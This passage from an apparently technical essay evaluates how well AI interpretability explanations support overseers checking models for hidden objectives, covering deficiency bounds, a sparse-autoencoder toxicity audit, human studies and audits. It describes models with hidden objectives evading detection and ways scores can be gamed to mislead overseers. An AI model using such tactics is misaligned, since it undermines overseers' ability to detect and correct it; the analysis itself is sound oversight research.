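where N is 1 if a new kind of failure appeared and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. The stake grows as long as nothing new appears. A large stake is evidence against u, and the method combines bets of different sizes and starting times so that the developer can stop whenever the limit is low enough.

Li and colleagues extend the method to cases where the test tasks come from a different distribution than real use, and where cheap automated judges sometimes mislabel failures. This could help find new ways an explanation goes wrong. But someone still has to recognise each failure, and a hidden objective might produce outputs that look harmless.

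### Ideal and actual readers

Deficiency describes an ideal reader of the explanation. Guo and colleagues distinguish what such a reader could gain from what people actually gain. Let V be the highest expected payoff that an ideal reasoner can reach with a given signal, X the input to a model, and A the decisions that people make without the explanation. They define three quantities:

- **Theoretic value** is V(X) − V(nothing), the most that anyone could gain from the information in the input.
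- **Human-complementary value** is V(X) − V(A), the most that anyone could gain beyond what people's own decisions already reflect.
- **Behavioural value** is the average payoff of people who see the explanation minus the average payoff of people who don't.

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, so if it is small, no explanation can help much with the task. To judge an explanation Z, Guo and colleagues split the theoretic value into V(Z) − V(nothing), which Z alone supplies, and V(X) − V(Z), which a reader would still have to get from the input. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the second part is at most the deficiency of Z relative to X.

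They split the human-complementary value in a similar way. An explanation contributes V(A and Z) − V(A) of it. A highly informative explanation can still contribute nothing if people would have reached the same conclusions without it.

### Does an explanation add anything for an ideal reasoner?

Guo and colleagues' result about explanations computed from a model's input X and prediction Ŷ, which add nothing for an ideal reasoner who has both, can be written as

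V(X, Ŷ, Z) = V(X, Ŷ).

The input and prediction determine the explanation, whatever the state. A reasoner who has both can therefore write the explanation, and a reasoner who has all three can ignore it. The signals with and without the explanation are thus garblings of each other, so by Blackwell's theorem they are equally valuable. If the input X contains everything the model uses, the prediction adds nothing either, because a reasoner who knows the model can compute it.

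This is reasonable when a doctor uses a fixed diagnostic model and the state is whether the patient has a disease. The explanation may still help a real doctor who can't extract all the information from an X-ray.

The premise fails when the unknown state is which model the overseer faces, because the rule that turns an input and a prediction into an explanation then differs between models. Suppose a benign model and a model with a hidden objective are equally common and give identical answers to every test prompt. An ideal reasoner who sees only the prompts and answers will misidentify the model half the time. Adding the explanation that flags 70% of models with a hidden objective and 30% of benign ones reduces the error rate to 30%.

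Hullman says both that an explanation can at best help someone extract information already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs, and that the model's information sets the limit on what an explanation can provide. For an overseer, only the second claim is correct, and only if the model's information includes its internals. The overseer should therefore use H instead of X as the benchmark. The theoretic value is then V(H) − V(nothing), and the deficiency δ(Z→H) bounds how much of this value the explanation omits.

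### The toxicity audit

Guo and colleagues' audit has this kind of state. They trained one small transformer on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments, then randomly assigned each test input to one of the two. The task was to say which model had produced the continuation. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features and used a language model, Qwen3-14B, to describe each feature in a sentence or two. Each explanation showed the one to five most important features for an input.

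The theoretic value of the features levelled off at three, when about 4% of the available improvement remained. Guo and colleagues then used Qwen3-14B to simulate the decision-maker, with and without the features. Accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but it rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05). The simulated decision-maker therefore used only a little of the available information. It also gained from the fourth and fifth features, which added almost nothing for an ideal reader.

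Because the inputs were assigned at random, the input text alone can't indicate which model produced the continuation. The benchmark is informative only because each input cluster also identifies the explanation under the nested clustering described earlier. The 4% figure therefore means that the three features supply about 96% of what the input, output and features supply together. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the model's internals the features omit.

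The small behavioural gain is also hard to interpret. The question in the prompts was whether the model was "toxic/harmful", but the correct answer depended on its training data. The prompts included neither the prior nor the scoring rule. Hullman lists both among the minimum that study participants need to know, and notes that researchers often score people on a different problem from the one they described. Some of the gap may therefore come from the instructions rather than a failure to use the features.

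### Two studies with human participants

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with people. In the first, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so they had a lot of room to improve. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model's predictions raised their accuracy by 0.10, and showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08.

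Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 0.07. The confidence intervals for the real and random highlights overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from the information the highlights gave about the model. An overseer who saw only the gain of 0.10 could easily conclude that people had understood the explanation.

In the second experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive. None of the four types of explanation changed accuracy by more than 0.02, and some appeared to lower it slightly for beer. One type supplied about half of the theoretic value on the book reviews, but nearly all the types added almost nothing to what people had already worked out. Guo and colleagues argue that their framework would have predicted this disappointing result before the study.

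An explanation may even make decisions worse, which can't happen to an ideal reader. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% when it had a tool that altered the target's activations to make it more honest. The altered models often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Other tools failed because the agent hardly used them. For example, in two thirds of the runs where it could have the target complete raw text, it never did so.

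The expected cost of an actual decision is therefore the sum of three amounts:

cost with H + (cost with Z − cost with H) + (actual cost − cost with Z).

The deficiency limits only the part of the cost that comes from what the explanation omits. In the running case, suppose the overseer ignores the explanation and approves every model, which costs an expected $5 million per model. Of this, $1.4 million would remain even with the internals, $1.8 million comes from what the explanation omits, and $1.8 million comes from not using it. Training the overseer to use the explanation could therefore save as much as a complete explanation would save an ideal reader.

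### The danger of a single number

A single number may give overseers more confidence than the evidence supports, and developers may optimise the number instead of the explanation. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how such optimisation can make an initially valid score unreliable. Researchers may check that a score tracks quality among existing systems, but developers then build new systems mainly to raise the score. The new systems differ from those the researchers checked, so the score may no longer track quality.

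*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates the problem with two sets of faithfulness metrics. One metric is how far a model's confidence falls when the words named in an explanation are removed from the input. The paper shows that adding a simple wrapper to an existing model can raise its faithfulness scores while leaving its predictions and explanations on the test set unchanged, so the explanations are no more useful to readers.

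Natural language autoencoders face the same risk. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that developers train and validate them with the same reconstruction score. The score compares each reconstruction with one target activation, not with a set of alternatives, so training does not require a description to rule out other accounts of the activation.

The best reply is that the true deficiency is the largest loss an overseer could suffer in any decision, relative to having H, rather than a proxy for that loss. For a fixed state and H, a developer can lower it only by giving an ideal reader more useful information. By contrast, a developer can raise the fraction of variance explained or the scores on faithfulness metrics without telling the overseer anything new.

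The reply is much weaker for an estimated deficiency, because a developer could lower the estimate by choosing a coarser H, leaving difficult objectives out of the list of states, or testing only on prompts where the explanation does well. They could also train the text and the reconstructor to share a code, which would give a low deficiency but leave a human reader with nothing useful.

An overseer can make this harder by fixing all seven items before anyone sees the results, keeping some planted objectives and test prompts secret from the developer, and using a reconstructor that the developer did not train. The overseer should also ask for the prior and loss under which the explanation does worst, because a concrete bad case is harder to overlook than a small number. These steps do not help with an objective that nobody thought to plant.

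If an overseer has only one decision to make and enough models whose state is known, they may not need a deficiency estimate. They can have readers make that decision using the explanation and measure the losses directly, which also includes the effect of the readers' mistakes. A deficiency estimate is more useful when the explanation will be used for decisions that nobody can list in advance.
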